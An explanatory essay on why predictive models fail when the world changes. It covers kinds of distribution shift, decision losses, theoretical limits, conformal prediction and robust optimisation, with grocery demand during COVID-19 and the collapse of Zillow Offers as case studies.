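# Forecasting how predictive models fail when the world changes

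## How a changed world breaks a predictive model

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it. Banks use such models to judge which borrowers will repay, and supermarkets use them to decide how much milk to order. To build nearly all of these models, developers gather past cases for which they have both the facts and the outcome, and use a fitting procedure to find a relation between the two. If that relation later changes, the model keeps applying the old one.

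Economists faced this problem long before machine learning. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) recalls a warning from October 1941 that the relations of 1935–39 "may not exist at all today". The COVID-19 pandemic caused the same problem for a great many models within a few weeks.

### Fitting a model and checking it

A supermarket chain might want to predict how many packs of toilet paper each store will sell next week. For each store and past week, its records contain inputs x (the price, any promotion, the season, the kind of customers) and an outcome y, the number of packs sold. Fitting a model means choosing, from a family of formulas f, the one that minimises the average squared difference between f(x) and y over those records. A flexible enough formula can do this by memorising the records, including their chance variation, so a small error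 on the data used for fitting is little evidence that the model will predict new sales well. Developers therefore hold back some records, fit the model on the rest, and measure its error on the held-back records. Forecasters usually hold back whole past periods, and this version of the check is called a backtest.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the held-out result as an unbiased estimate of the model's true error, with an uncertainty that shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out records. The true error is the model's error on the population that supplied those records. If the chain holds out ten times as many store-weeks from 2017 to 2019, it can estimate more precisely how the model would do in another week like those, but not how it would do in the third week of March 2020.

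According to Castle and colleagues, traditional forecasting practice assumes that the model represents the process well and that the structure of the economy stays much the same over the forecast period. The first assumption is nearly always false, but this is fairly harmless. If the chain's model leaves out the weather, its forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but the omission reduced accuracy by the same amount in the held-out weeks, so the larger errors are expected.

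Forecasts suffer most when the structure of the process changes. If average sales jump from 1,000 packs a week to 2,000, a model tied to the old average will forecast about 1,000 packs too few every week until someone re-estimates it, even if it matched the old process perfectly. Models that pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average do especially badly, because they keep returning to an average that no longer holds. If the effects of price and promotion change while average sales stay the same, the errors grow, but some forecasts are too high and others too low.

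### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians write the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y as P(x, y), and they can factor it in two ways. The first is P(x), the mix of inputs, times P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. The second is P(y), the frequency of each outcome, times P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for a given outcome. The named kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

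In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. According to *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), online grocery shoppers before the pandemic were mostly city dwellers at ease with technology, and then a much broader public joined them. If the suburban pensioners who joined in March 2020 ordered the same things as the few already on file, only the mix had changed. A demand model can still go wrong, because it has data on few such customers and may fit them poorly.

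**Label shift** is a change in the frequency of outcomes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. It is the natural assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, a demand model might use the morning's till receipts to estimate whether a product faces a surge that day. If 90% of surge days and 10% of ordinary days have a busy morning, the probability of a surge after a busy morning is only about 8% when surges occur on 1% of days, but 90% when they occur on half of days. A model fitted when surges were rare would still estimate about 8% after they became common. Surges did become common in 2020. McGill Delve, a McGill University publication, reports that sales of toilet paper, canned soup and household cleaners doubled, and in some cases tripled, from about mid-March of that year.

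Under **concept shift**, the same inputs lead to different outcomes than before. Hand sanitizer is a clear example from groceries. A demand model fitted before 2020 would have learned how sales vary with price, but Adulyasak and colleagues note that shoppers bought sanitizer at unprecedented prices during the first wave of the pandemic. Even if the price, store and season all matched an old record, sales would still be very different. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the term for changes in what a label means, while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies it, along with the name "concept drift", to any change in P(y | x). The wider definition is more useful for demand. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the learning procedure has no information about the change.

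A **structural break** is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, as opposed to ordinary variation. The term describes how long a change lasts, so a break can involve any of the shifts above. In *Post-script*, a note on retail forecasting, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) contrast two changes that would both have looked like spikes on a sales chart. Promotions on staples such as olive oil had enormous effects early in the pandemic, probably because people were hoarding, and Fildes and colleagues expected no repeat in normal times. Face masks and hand sanitizer had structural breaks in both their ordinary sales and their response to promotions, and Fildes and colleagues expected higher demand for years. One product can undergo both lasting and temporary changes. For example, Adulyasak and colleagues thought the willingness to pay exorbitant prices for sanitizer would probably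 pass.

A pandemic brings several of these changes at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with the American grocery delivery company's technology chief, reports that the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month, while shoppers found nearly 30% fewer of the items that customers ordered. People were also going to the shops less often and buying more on each visit. A model for choosing promotions could attribute the bigger baskets to whatever promotion was running and recommend it again. Hotels and holiday lets had a similar problem. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) observes that, besides reducing bookings, the pandemic changed where guests came from and how far ahead they booked. It adds that standard tests for breaks, which check a single series for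 a change of level, are poorly suited to changes of that sort.

A grocer refitting a predictive model in April 2020 would have found it very hard to tell how much of the change in food spending would last. American spending at grocery stores and similar retailers rose 25% from its February 2020 level of $63 billion, according to The Packer's *USDA looks at retail, foodservice sales trends*. In April, such retailers took about two-thirds of all food spending, a record according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *For the second time in 25 years, annual U.S. food spending declined*. Much of that later reversed. The American Farm Bureau Federation puts the rebound in spending on food away from home at 25% in 2021 and 15% in 2022, and by 2024 Americans were spending 40% more on it than on food at home. Yet Marchesi and Zachary (2025) followed behaviour from 2019 to 2024 in *Investigating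 the lasting changes in consumer food consumption and acquisition*, and still found more eating at home and less eating out in the most recent period. The two findings may be compatible, since spending depends on restaurant prices as well as on how often people eat out.

### From prediction to decision to loss

A wrong forecast does harm only when someone acts on it. The prediction, the decision a company bases on it, and the business that depends on that decision can each fail without the other two failing.

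Instacart has described how it uses a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given store. The company sets a threshold and offers customers the items that score above it. Customers who then receive complete orders are twice as likely to come back as those who get few of their items.

*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of the accuracy of Instacart's availability model fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020. Decisions based on the model also depend on the threshold for showing an item as available. If the threshold is too high, customers don't see some goods that are on the shelf, and if it is too low, they are offered goods that are not. The best threshold changes with stock and demand, and Instacart built a system for adjusting thresholds in a crisis without retraining the model.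 This can partly improve decisions while the predictions are still poor. Instacart also needed hundreds of thousands of new shoppers to carry out the orders, so better predictions and thresholds alone would not have been enough.

The same chain applies to iBuyers, companies that make quick cash offers for homes, priced largely by algorithm, and then resell the homes. Zillow Offers, the best-known iBuyer failure, had to forecast a home's resale price, base an offer on that forecast, and make its money from the difference between the two prices.

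The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to the size of the loss from acting on the prediction. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1. The other's cost depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number x, and falls below 1 when x exceeds about 1. The line that fits the cost data best by the usual measure predicts that this happens only when x exceeds 4, so someone relying on it would wrongly take the fixed-cost route whenever x is between 1 and 4. A line with a much worse fit puts the threshold in about the right place and gives nearly optimal choices. Liu then raises the variable cost by 5 wherever x is below 1. Standard measures of the distance between data sets register a large change, but the best choice stays the same in every condition.

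Suppose a haulage firm has a fixed route that costs $100 a trip, and its model forecasts that another road will cost $99. The firm sends 100,000 trips by the other road, but the real cost is $103. Each trip costs $3 more than the fixed route, so a forecast error of $4 a trip loses the firm $300,000. If the forecast had been $150 and the real cost $250, the error would have been twenty-five times as large, but the firm would have lost nothing, because it would have kept to the fixed route even with a correct forecast.

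In this example, the loss on any single trip is never larger than the error. The small error becomes expensive because the predicted and true values fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, and because the firm repeats the decision many times before anyone checks. The review *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) credits Elmachtoub and Grigas with the more general result that small prediction errors can cause large decision errors. A fall in accuracy from 93% to 61% is therefore a reason to calculate the damage, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

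### Failure modes, stress tests and the alternatives

A failure mode is one specific way a system can go wrong, with its cause and its consequence. For example, households stockpile toilet paper ahead of a lockdown, the model forecasts an ordinary week, and the store reorders the usual quantity and runs out. "The pandemic breaks the demand model" is too vague to count as a failure mode or to calculate anything from.

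A stress test calculates how a model, or the business that relies on it, would perform under a stated adverse change. Suppose a store holds 2,000 packs of toilet paper, receives 1,000 a week and normally sells 1,000 a week. If demand doubles, stock falls by 1,000 a week and the shelf is empty in two weeks. If demand triples, it is empty in one. A per-customer limit that held sales to 1,500 a week would make the stock last four weeks. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend a simulation tool that does roughly this for each product and store, to be used once a retailer detects unusual demand. But a planner could have done the same calculation in January 2020, before there was any unusual demand to detect. The harder part is thinking of the possibility that demand for toilet paper might double.

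Forecasting a model's failures is different from detecting drift and retraining, which companies describe more often. Detecting drift means monitoring a model in use for signs that the incoming data, or the model's errors, no longer fit the old pattern. A retailer might watch a few products and city stores where panic buying tends to show first. Such monitoring can help only after shoppers have changed their behaviour. It also has to be built, because machine-learning systems in general "are not even good at noticing" such changes, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

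Retraining means refitting the model to newer records. Instacart cut the period its availability model looked back on from 30 days to a week, and at times to three days, which made the data more recent but left less of it. Newer records can also mislead. An empty shelf produces zero sales, so a model refitted carelessly on late March could forecast no demand for toilet paper, and Fildes and colleagues say retailers have to mark such weeks as invalid. Some data from before the pandemic is still worth keeping, because many models need the volume and a good deal of behaviour carried on as before, such as people buying buns with their hot dogs.

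Someone who forecasts failures in advance has no data from the changed world. They have to rely on reasoning about the model's assumptions, records of earlier disruptions, and calculations like the one above. Their forecasts lead to preparations such as spare stock, a cash reserve, or a rule for when people take over from the model. How much this adds to monitoring and retraining depends on the decision. According to CSET, machine learning copes best where fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. A grocer who orders too little flour on Monday can often order more on Thursday, so quick retraining may be nearly as good as foresight. Foresight probably matters more to a company that buys houses, because it learns what they will sell for only months later, when it already owns many more.

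## What theory says can be known before the change

A company can use its past records to calculate how its model would do on a different mix of familiar cases. If familiar cases began to turn out differently, the company would also need an assumption about the new outcomes. Statisticians and economists have proved several versions of this limit. They have also found guarantees that hold for every change up to a size stated in advance.

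### Splitting a rise in error

Suppose an online grocer uses a model to predict how much each customer will spend in a week, and sorts its customers into groups. Write p for a group's share of all customers and e for the model's average error on that group. The average error over all customers, R, is the sum of p × e over the groups. After some change the shares are p′, the errors are e′ and the average is R′. Adding and subtracting the sum of p′ × e gives

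R′ − R = Σ (p′ − p)e + Σ p′(e′ − e)

The first sum, the mix term, is the effect the new mix of customers would have if the error on each group stayed the same. The second, the relation term, is the effect of the change in each group's error, weighted by the new mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to diagnose models after a change. It attributes the mix term to covariate shift and the relation term to concept shift, which it calls outcome shift.

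| Customers | Share before | Error before | Share after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80% | $10 | 50% | $15 |
| Suburban | 20% | $20 | 50% | $30 |

With these figures, the average error rises from $12 to $22.50. The mix term accounts for −0.3 × $10 + 0.3 × $20 = $3 of the rise, and the relation term for 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $10 = $7.50. This split depends partly on the order in which the changes are applied. Applying the change in errors before the change in mix would attribute $6 to the relation and $4.50 to the mix, because the share of suburban customers and the model's error on them both increase.

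The grocer could have calculated the mix term in advance for any mix of customers. If suburban customers make up a share s and each group's error stays the same, the average error is $10 + $10 × s, which is $15 when s is one half and $20 when every customer is suburban. A new mix alone cannot raise the average above the error on the worst group. The calculation needs enough suburban customers on file to estimate their $20 error reliably, and the newcomers must resemble them. If the suburban customers on file are young families and the newcomers are pensioners, the group's error can change even though no household has changed its habits.

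The relation term depends on e′, the errors on outcomes that haven't happened yet. The old records would be the same whether the suburban error was about to rise to $30, rise to $300 or fall to $5, so no analysis of those records alone can determine which will happen.

Even after a change, some of a model's loss in accuracy is hard to attribute to a cause. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs, which was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They train a second model to predict which state a person comes from, and treat the people it can't classify confidently as common to both states. For those people, they can compare the first model's error in the two states. For kinds of people who live only in Maryland, there is no West Virginia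 error to compare, so they put the poor predictions for them into a separate term. The method also needs some employment outcomes from Maryland, and a forecaster working before a change has no outcomes from after it.

### Inputs that never varied

A model can also fail when the true relation has been stable all along, if the relation involves something that never varied in the records. Take a company that renovates houses and has always paid its contractors $50 an hour. Two of its analysts each fit a model of renovation costs:

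- Model A: cost = $5,000 + $50 × hours of work
- Model B: cost = $5,000 + hourly rate × hours of work

Models A and B both predict $25,000 for a house that needs 400 hours of labour, and they agree on every other house in the records, so any backtest gives them the same score. If a labour shortage then raises the hourly rate to $75, model A still predicts $25,000, but model B predicts $35,000.

Infinitely many other models fit equally well. They all have the form

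cost = $5,000 + $50 × hours + k × (rate − $50) × hours

where k = 0 gives model A and k = 1 gives model B. At a rate of $50 the last part is zero whatever k is, so the records contain no evidence about k, and ten times as many records at $50 would contain no more. Slight variation hardly helps. If rates had ranged from $49 to $51, they would have moved the cost of a 400-hour house by only $400 either way, which would easily get lost among the ordinary differences between houses.

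Model B is probably better, but the analysts' evidence for this comes from invoices, which show that contractors bill by the hour. Even then, k might be below 1 if the formula uses the originally planned hours and the company would do less work on each house when labour became more expensive.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at a large American online retailer. In September 2013, developers built a model to predict which new customers would stop buying. It takes about a year to find out whether a customer has left, so the most recent customers with known outcomes had joined in September 2012, and until then no promotion had taken more than 20% off. In October 2012, the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" offer. Duan and colleagues measured the probability that a model ranks a random customer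 who left above a random customer who stayed. On customers who joined from October 2013, this probability fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network, and by about as much for another kind of model.

In the old data, customers who got large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but in the new data they were less likely to. Duan and colleagues class this as concept shift. Another possibility is that very large discounts would always have kept customers, but the old records contained no discounts that large. The developers could not have told these explanations apart from their training data, but they could have known about the promotion, which was nearly a year old when they built the model.

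### What no learning procedure can guarantee

A cleverer procedure might be expected to do better, especially if it could look at some of the new cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this more favourable setting. Their learner receives past cases with known outcomes, plus a sample of new cases without outcomes. By any method it likes, it must produce a classifier, a rule that predicts yes or no for each new case. They examined three assumptions that people often make in order to justify such learning:

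- **Covariate shift.** Only the mix of inputs has changed.
- **Similar inputs.** The new mix of inputs is close to the old one. To measure the distance, take two classifiers from the family under consideration and find the share of cases on which they disagree, among old cases and among new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of classifiers.
- **A shared classifier.** Some single classifier in the family has a low error on old and new cases alike. The lowest achievable sum of its two errors is called λ.

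Earlier work had shown that a model's error rises little when the new inputs resemble the old ones and a single classifier can work well on both. The rise is at most the distance between the old and new inputs plus λ, the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier can achieve. With an old error of 5%, a distance of 0.04 and a λ of 0.03, the new error is at most 12%. But λ depends on the outcomes of the new cases, which nobody has yet. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists several dozen bounds of this kind and marks most as containing a term that is impossible to estimate.

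Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either of the other two assumptions. If we assume covariate shift and only one of those two, then for any learning procedure and any amount of data, there is a situation in which both assumptions hold but the procedure has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new cases wrong.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a company has only ever sold houses with odd street numbers, and all of them sold within three months. It now buys the even-numbered houses on the same street. The inputs are similar, since both sets of numbers are spread along the street in almost the same way. In one world every even-numbered house also sells within three months, and in the other none does. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no house number is in both sets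 and so none has changed its outcome. The company has the same data in both worlds. Whatever classifier it chooses, the error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong about at least half the even-numbered houses.

A standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight past cases until their mix resembles the new one, but Ben-David and colleagues show that this can backfire. Suppose each case has a score between 0 and 1. Past outcomes were all yes except for scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and every new case scores above 0.95. The available classifiers predict yes below some threshold and no above it. The best fit to the past puts the threshold at 0.85, so it predicts no for all the new cases. Reweighting concentrates on past cases above 0.95, so the classifier predicts yes instead. The learner has the same data whether or not the relation between score and outcome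 has changed. If it hasn't changed, reweighting cuts the error on new cases from 100% to zero. If outcomes above 0.95 have switched to no, reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%.

These worst cases rule out a guarantee, but they don't imply that models usually do this badly, and Ben-David and colleagues say that such learning works in practice. A property company has good reason to expect even-numbered houses to sell much like odd-numbered ones, but that reason comes from general knowledge of streets. The sales records are equally consistent with the opposite.

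Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, in some settings, new cases reduce the number of past outcomes a learner needs, even when the new cases' own outcomes are unknown. However, the total number of cases required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a newer approach in which the learner may make no prediction if a test shows that the new cases are too unlike the old. Someone forecasting in January 2020 how a model would fail in April could have used neither idea, because they had no sample of April's cases.

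### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

A more modest aim is to estimate how accurate the existing model will be without changing it, but in general this is no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new mix of inputs, one can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by making assumptions that leave exactly one possibility for the new relation P(y | x). Assuming covariate shift is enough if every new input also occurred in the old data. Assuming label shift is also enough, but the two assumptions can give very different estimates.

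The earlier surge-day example shows how large the difference is. When surges occur on 1% of days, a surge follows only about 8% of busy mornings. A model that must predict yes or no therefore always predicts no surge, and it is wrong on 1% of days. Now suppose half of all mornings become busy.

Under covariate shift, a surge still follows 8% of busy mornings and hardly any quiet ones, so the model is wrong on about 4% of days. Under label shift, 90% of surge days and 10% of ordinary days still have busy mornings. Half of all mornings can then be busy only if half of all days are surge days, so the model is wrong on 50% of days. The morning receipts are the same in both cases, so the grocer has to judge which is more plausible from what it knows about why people are shopping.

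Practical methods rely on assumptions. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's own confidence in its predictions. If the model is right on 90% of held-out past cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 70% of new cases exceed it, they estimate the new accuracy at 70%. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. Garg and colleagues point out that it must fail on some shifts. In a pure concept shift, for instance, the inputs look the same as before, so the model's confidence and the 90% estimate don't change, however many predictions are now wrong.

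### Ranges with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, turns a model's single prediction into a range with guaranteed coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the range. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version. For example, a company might fit a model of house prices, hold back 99 sales and record the size of the model's error on each. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest of these errors, say $20,000. If the model predicts $300,000 for the next house, the range is $280,000 to $320,000.

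The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new sale comes from the same process as the 99, or more generally if the 100 sales are exchangeable (any ordering of them was equally likely), then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, or slightly more if some errors tie. This holds for any model, though a poor one has larger errors and so produces wider ranges.

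If prices fall, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Suppose the model's predictions were as likely to be too high as too low, and then every resale price drops by $20,000. A sale now stays inside the range only if the house would have sold for at least the predicted price before the drop. Coverage falls from 90% to at most 50%, but the company still labels its ranges 90%.

Barber and colleagues derived a limit on such losses. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the sales are independent and each past sale's distribution is 0.02 from the new one, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 86% in this example. The guarantee falls to 16% at a distance of 0.5 and to nothing at 1, though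 true coverage may be much higher than the bound. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a case in which bounds of this type guarantee nothing, while a bound based on a less demanding distance still allows 90% coverage, given enough data. Nobody knows either distance before a change.

Giving recent sales more weight helps after a break. If each sale counts for 99% as much as the one after it, Barber and colleagues' bound limits the loss of coverage to 0.99 to the power k, where k is the number of sales since the break. At the break, the bound allows a complete loss. The limit falls to 37 percentage points after 100 sales and about 5 after 300. On records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues say that when the new distribution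 is nothing like the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

Another approach widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. For a 90% target, one miss changes the setting as much as nine hits. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) refines this method, and the refined version adapted well to changing COVID-19 case counts. It needs a steady supply of prompt outcomes, which a house-buying company lacks. A study of supply-chain forecasts, covered later with other models used during the pandemic, measured how often the ranges contained the actual outcome.

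### When people respond to the decision

Sometimes the change comes from the decision that the model was meant to inform. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time fitted equations to past data, inserted a proposed tax or monetary policy, and simulated the result. But the equations' parameters reflect how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so it changes the parameters, and the simulation relies on relationships that no longer hold.

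One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose households spend 90% of their permanent income, roughly what they expect to earn over the long run, and ignore temporary gains and losses. If half of the variation in income has been temporary, spending in past data will rise by only 45 cents for each extra dollar of income. A government that used this relationship to forecast the effect of a permanent $1,000 tax cut would predict $450 of extra spending per household, but the actual increase would be $900. The forecast is wrong even though households' preferences haven't changed, because the equation was fitted to a mix of temporary and permanent income changes and the tax cut is entirely permanent.

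Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts give no evidence about how well a model's equations would predict the effects of a new policy. He observed that forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting them by the size of recent errors, which kept short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relations drifted.

The same applies to a company that changes its own policy. The retailer with the "buy one, get two free" offer changed what a discount meant to its customers. A company that starts making higher offers for houses may find that different owners accept. In such cases, a forecaster applying the argument would examine every input that reflects somebody's choice. Better forecasts are still possible, since someone who understood why households save could have predicted the $900. But such a forecast requires a correct account of how people decide and how quickly they adjust,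 and past data may offer little help in checking that account.

### Breaks that nobody foresees

*Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) distinguishes three reasons a forecast can miss. *Intrinsic* unpredictability is ordinary chance within a known distribution, as with a fair die. *Instance* unpredictability comes from distributions that occasionally produce an extreme value, whose timing and size nobody can foresee even if they know the odds. *Extrinsic* unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts at an unexpected time, as if someone had swapped the die. Forecasters can in principle calculate the probabilities beforehand for the first two kinds, but not for the third.

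A rare extreme and a shift can look the same at first, but later outcomes usually distinguish them soon after. For any distribution with finite variance, an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100, so two independent ones in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, outcomes cluster around the new mean, so values that were once extraordinary become normal. A grocer that sells twice the usual amount of toilet paper for a second week in a row has much better evidence of a shift than it had after the first week.

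Hendry and Mizon distinguish explaining a break from forecasting it. After a break, an economist can add a term for the shift and fit the whole history well. Forecasting it would have required accurate current data, a period without freak outcomes, and knowledge of the relation that would hold next, which they compare to needing a crystal ball. A good fit to past breaks is therefore weak evidence that a model would have foreseen them. They suggest limiting the damage by using forecasts that recover quickly. In the earlier example, where toilet paper sales double from 1,000 packs a week, a forecast that repeats last week's figure is off by 1,000 packs in the first week and roughly right after that.

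In theory, some shifts can be foreseen. A process may be unpredictable from the usual economic variables but partly predictable from other information, such as information about the causes of shifts. In January 2020, a supermarket's sales history contained no hint of a pandemic, but news reports from China did. It can also be possible to work out what a shift would do without being able to foresee it. A company that doesn't know whether labour costs will jump next year can still calculate what a jump to $75 an hour would cost it.

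### Guarantees over a stated set of changes

Robust optimisation builds on that kind of calculation. Developers state a set of possible changes, find each model's worst possible result within that set, and choose the model whose worst result is best, rather than the one with the lowest average error on past data. Duan and colleagues recommend a version called distributionally robust optimisation, in which the set consists of probability distributions.

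In the grocer's case, the existing model has an error of $10 on city customers and $20 on suburban ones. Suppose a second model has errors of $13 and $15. With 20% suburban customers, the existing model's average error is $12 and the second model's is $13.40. If the suburban share could rise as high as 60%, their worst average errors are $16 and $14.20, so the grocer would choose the second model. Its average error is $1.40 higher in normal times, but is guaranteed not to exceed $14.20 at any suburban share up to 60%.

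The same idea can protect coverage. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, handle the two kinds of change separately. They estimate the new mix of inputs from a sample of new cases. That sample doesn't show how the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, so they assume a limit on how far it has moved and widen the ranges enough to cover the worst case within that limit. Treating both kinds of change as unknown would also give a guarantee, but the ranges would often be needlessly wide.

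If the total variation distance between the old and new worlds is at most 5 percentage points, no event's probability changes by more than that. A range with 95% coverage in the old world then has at least 90% in the new one, so the house-price company would use its 95th smallest error instead of its 90th. If probabilities can change by 10 points, the company needs a range that contained every possible outcome in the old world, which can't be determined from 99 sales. If they can change by more than 10 points, a range chosen from the old distribution alone can guarantee 90% coverage only if it includes every conceivable price.

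Such guarantees hold only for changes inside the set. The grocer's limit of $14.20 on the average error applies if the suburban share is at most 60% and the error on each group stays the same. At a share of 80%, the average error is $14.60, slightly over the limit. If the share stays at 60% but the suburban error doubles to $30, the average error rises to $23.20, because the set allowed for changes in the mix of groups but not in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

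A mathematical procedure can search a set for its worst member, and a later section describes experiments that do so with real data. But the procedure can't determine from old records how large the set should be or which inputs should be allowed to vary. Someone at the renovation company has to consider that contractor rates could rise and decide whether to plan for $75 or $90 an hour. Planning for $90 raises the worst-case cost of a 400-hour house from $35,000 to $41,000.

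## The collapse of Zillow Offers

Zillow runs some of the most visited property websites in the United States and publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value. In 2018 it started a business called Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to homeowners, renovated the homes it bought and resold them. When Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the business, it had agreed to buy thousands of homes for more than it expected to recover.

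Zillow blamed the collapse of Zillow Offers on its inability to forecast home prices, and people often cite the case as the failure of an algorithm. Zillow was also short of renovation workers, and its investors allege that managers deliberately raised offers above the algorithm's prices. These problems require different precautions, so it matters how well the evidence supports each explanation.

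### From the first purchases to the closure

An iBuyer buys a home now and sells it months later, so it needs to forecast the home's price as well as estimate its current value. On Zillow's earnings call of 2 November 2021, Rich Barton, the chief executive and co-founder, said the business had depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. The aim was to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker earns a little on each of many deals by making trading quick and easy, and tries not to depend on whether prices rise or fall.

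Barton said that Zillow had tested this idea with historical data and countless simulations. Zillow told investors that its unit economics should stay within 2% of break-even. Unit economics here means the average gain or loss on a home, as a share of its sale price, after the direct costs of buying, renovating, holding and selling it.

When the pandemic began, the housing market froze for a while, and then a shortage of homes for sale drove prices up at a rate that Barton called unprecedented. Zillow Offers' revenue was about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2020 but only $186 million in the third quarter, according to the accounts that Zillow (2021) published with its closure announcement. By the third quarter of 2021, quarterly revenue was back up to $1.17 billion.

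In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow's unit economics reached +576 basis points, nearly three times the limit it had set itself. Although this was good for shareholders, it was an early sign that homes were selling for much more than the forecasts implied. Meanwhile, Zillow had decided to buy homes faster because of its first-quarter results.

*Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' lawsuit, dates the events that followed. On 17 October 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new purchases for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000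 homes to private equity investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

By then it expected unit economics of between −500 and −700 basis points in the fourth quarter. On a $400,000 home, the figures come to:

| | Basis points | Gain or loss on a $400,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow's target | −200 to +200 | −$8,000 to +$8,000 |
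| Second quarter of 2021 | +576 | +$23,040 |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 (expected) | −700 to −500 | −$28,000 to −$20,000 |

Zillow also recorded a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter. At the end of each quarter, it compared what its homes had cost, including renovation, with their estimated selling prices minus selling costs. Where the homes had cost more, it had to record the difference as a loss before they were sold. The write-down therefore depended on forecasts of home prices, which Zillow had just said it could not make well enough.

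Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. It expected to resell these homes for less than it would pay, but it had already signed the contracts, so its losses kept growing after it discovered the mistake. Closing the business would cost another $175 million to $230 million for expenses such as severance and cancelled leases.

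### A forecast that fell behind the market

Barton's main explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". In the question session, Zillow's executives said that the company's forecasts had not kept up with the acceleration in home prices in the first half of 2021. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for homes than it could expect to recover.

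An analyst on the call noted that the main price indices were still rising, and asked how much of the trouble came from the market and how much from over-optimistic forecasts. The short answer was that the trouble came from the forecasting.

A forecast can be badly wrong in this way even if prices keep rising. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 in July and a company plans to resell it in January. If prices have been rising by 1.5% a month and the model assumes that this will continue, it forecasts a resale price of about $437,000. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for about $412,000, so the forecast is $25,000, or about 6%, too high. A model that assumed 0.5% growth during the boom would have forecast a price $25,000 too low.

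Zillow has not published enough to show that its model extrapolated in this simple way. Still, such errors would fit both the large gain in the second quarter and the large expected loss in the fourth. They would also be an example of concept shift, since a house with the same features and current value would be worth a different amount six months later than the model had learned to expect.

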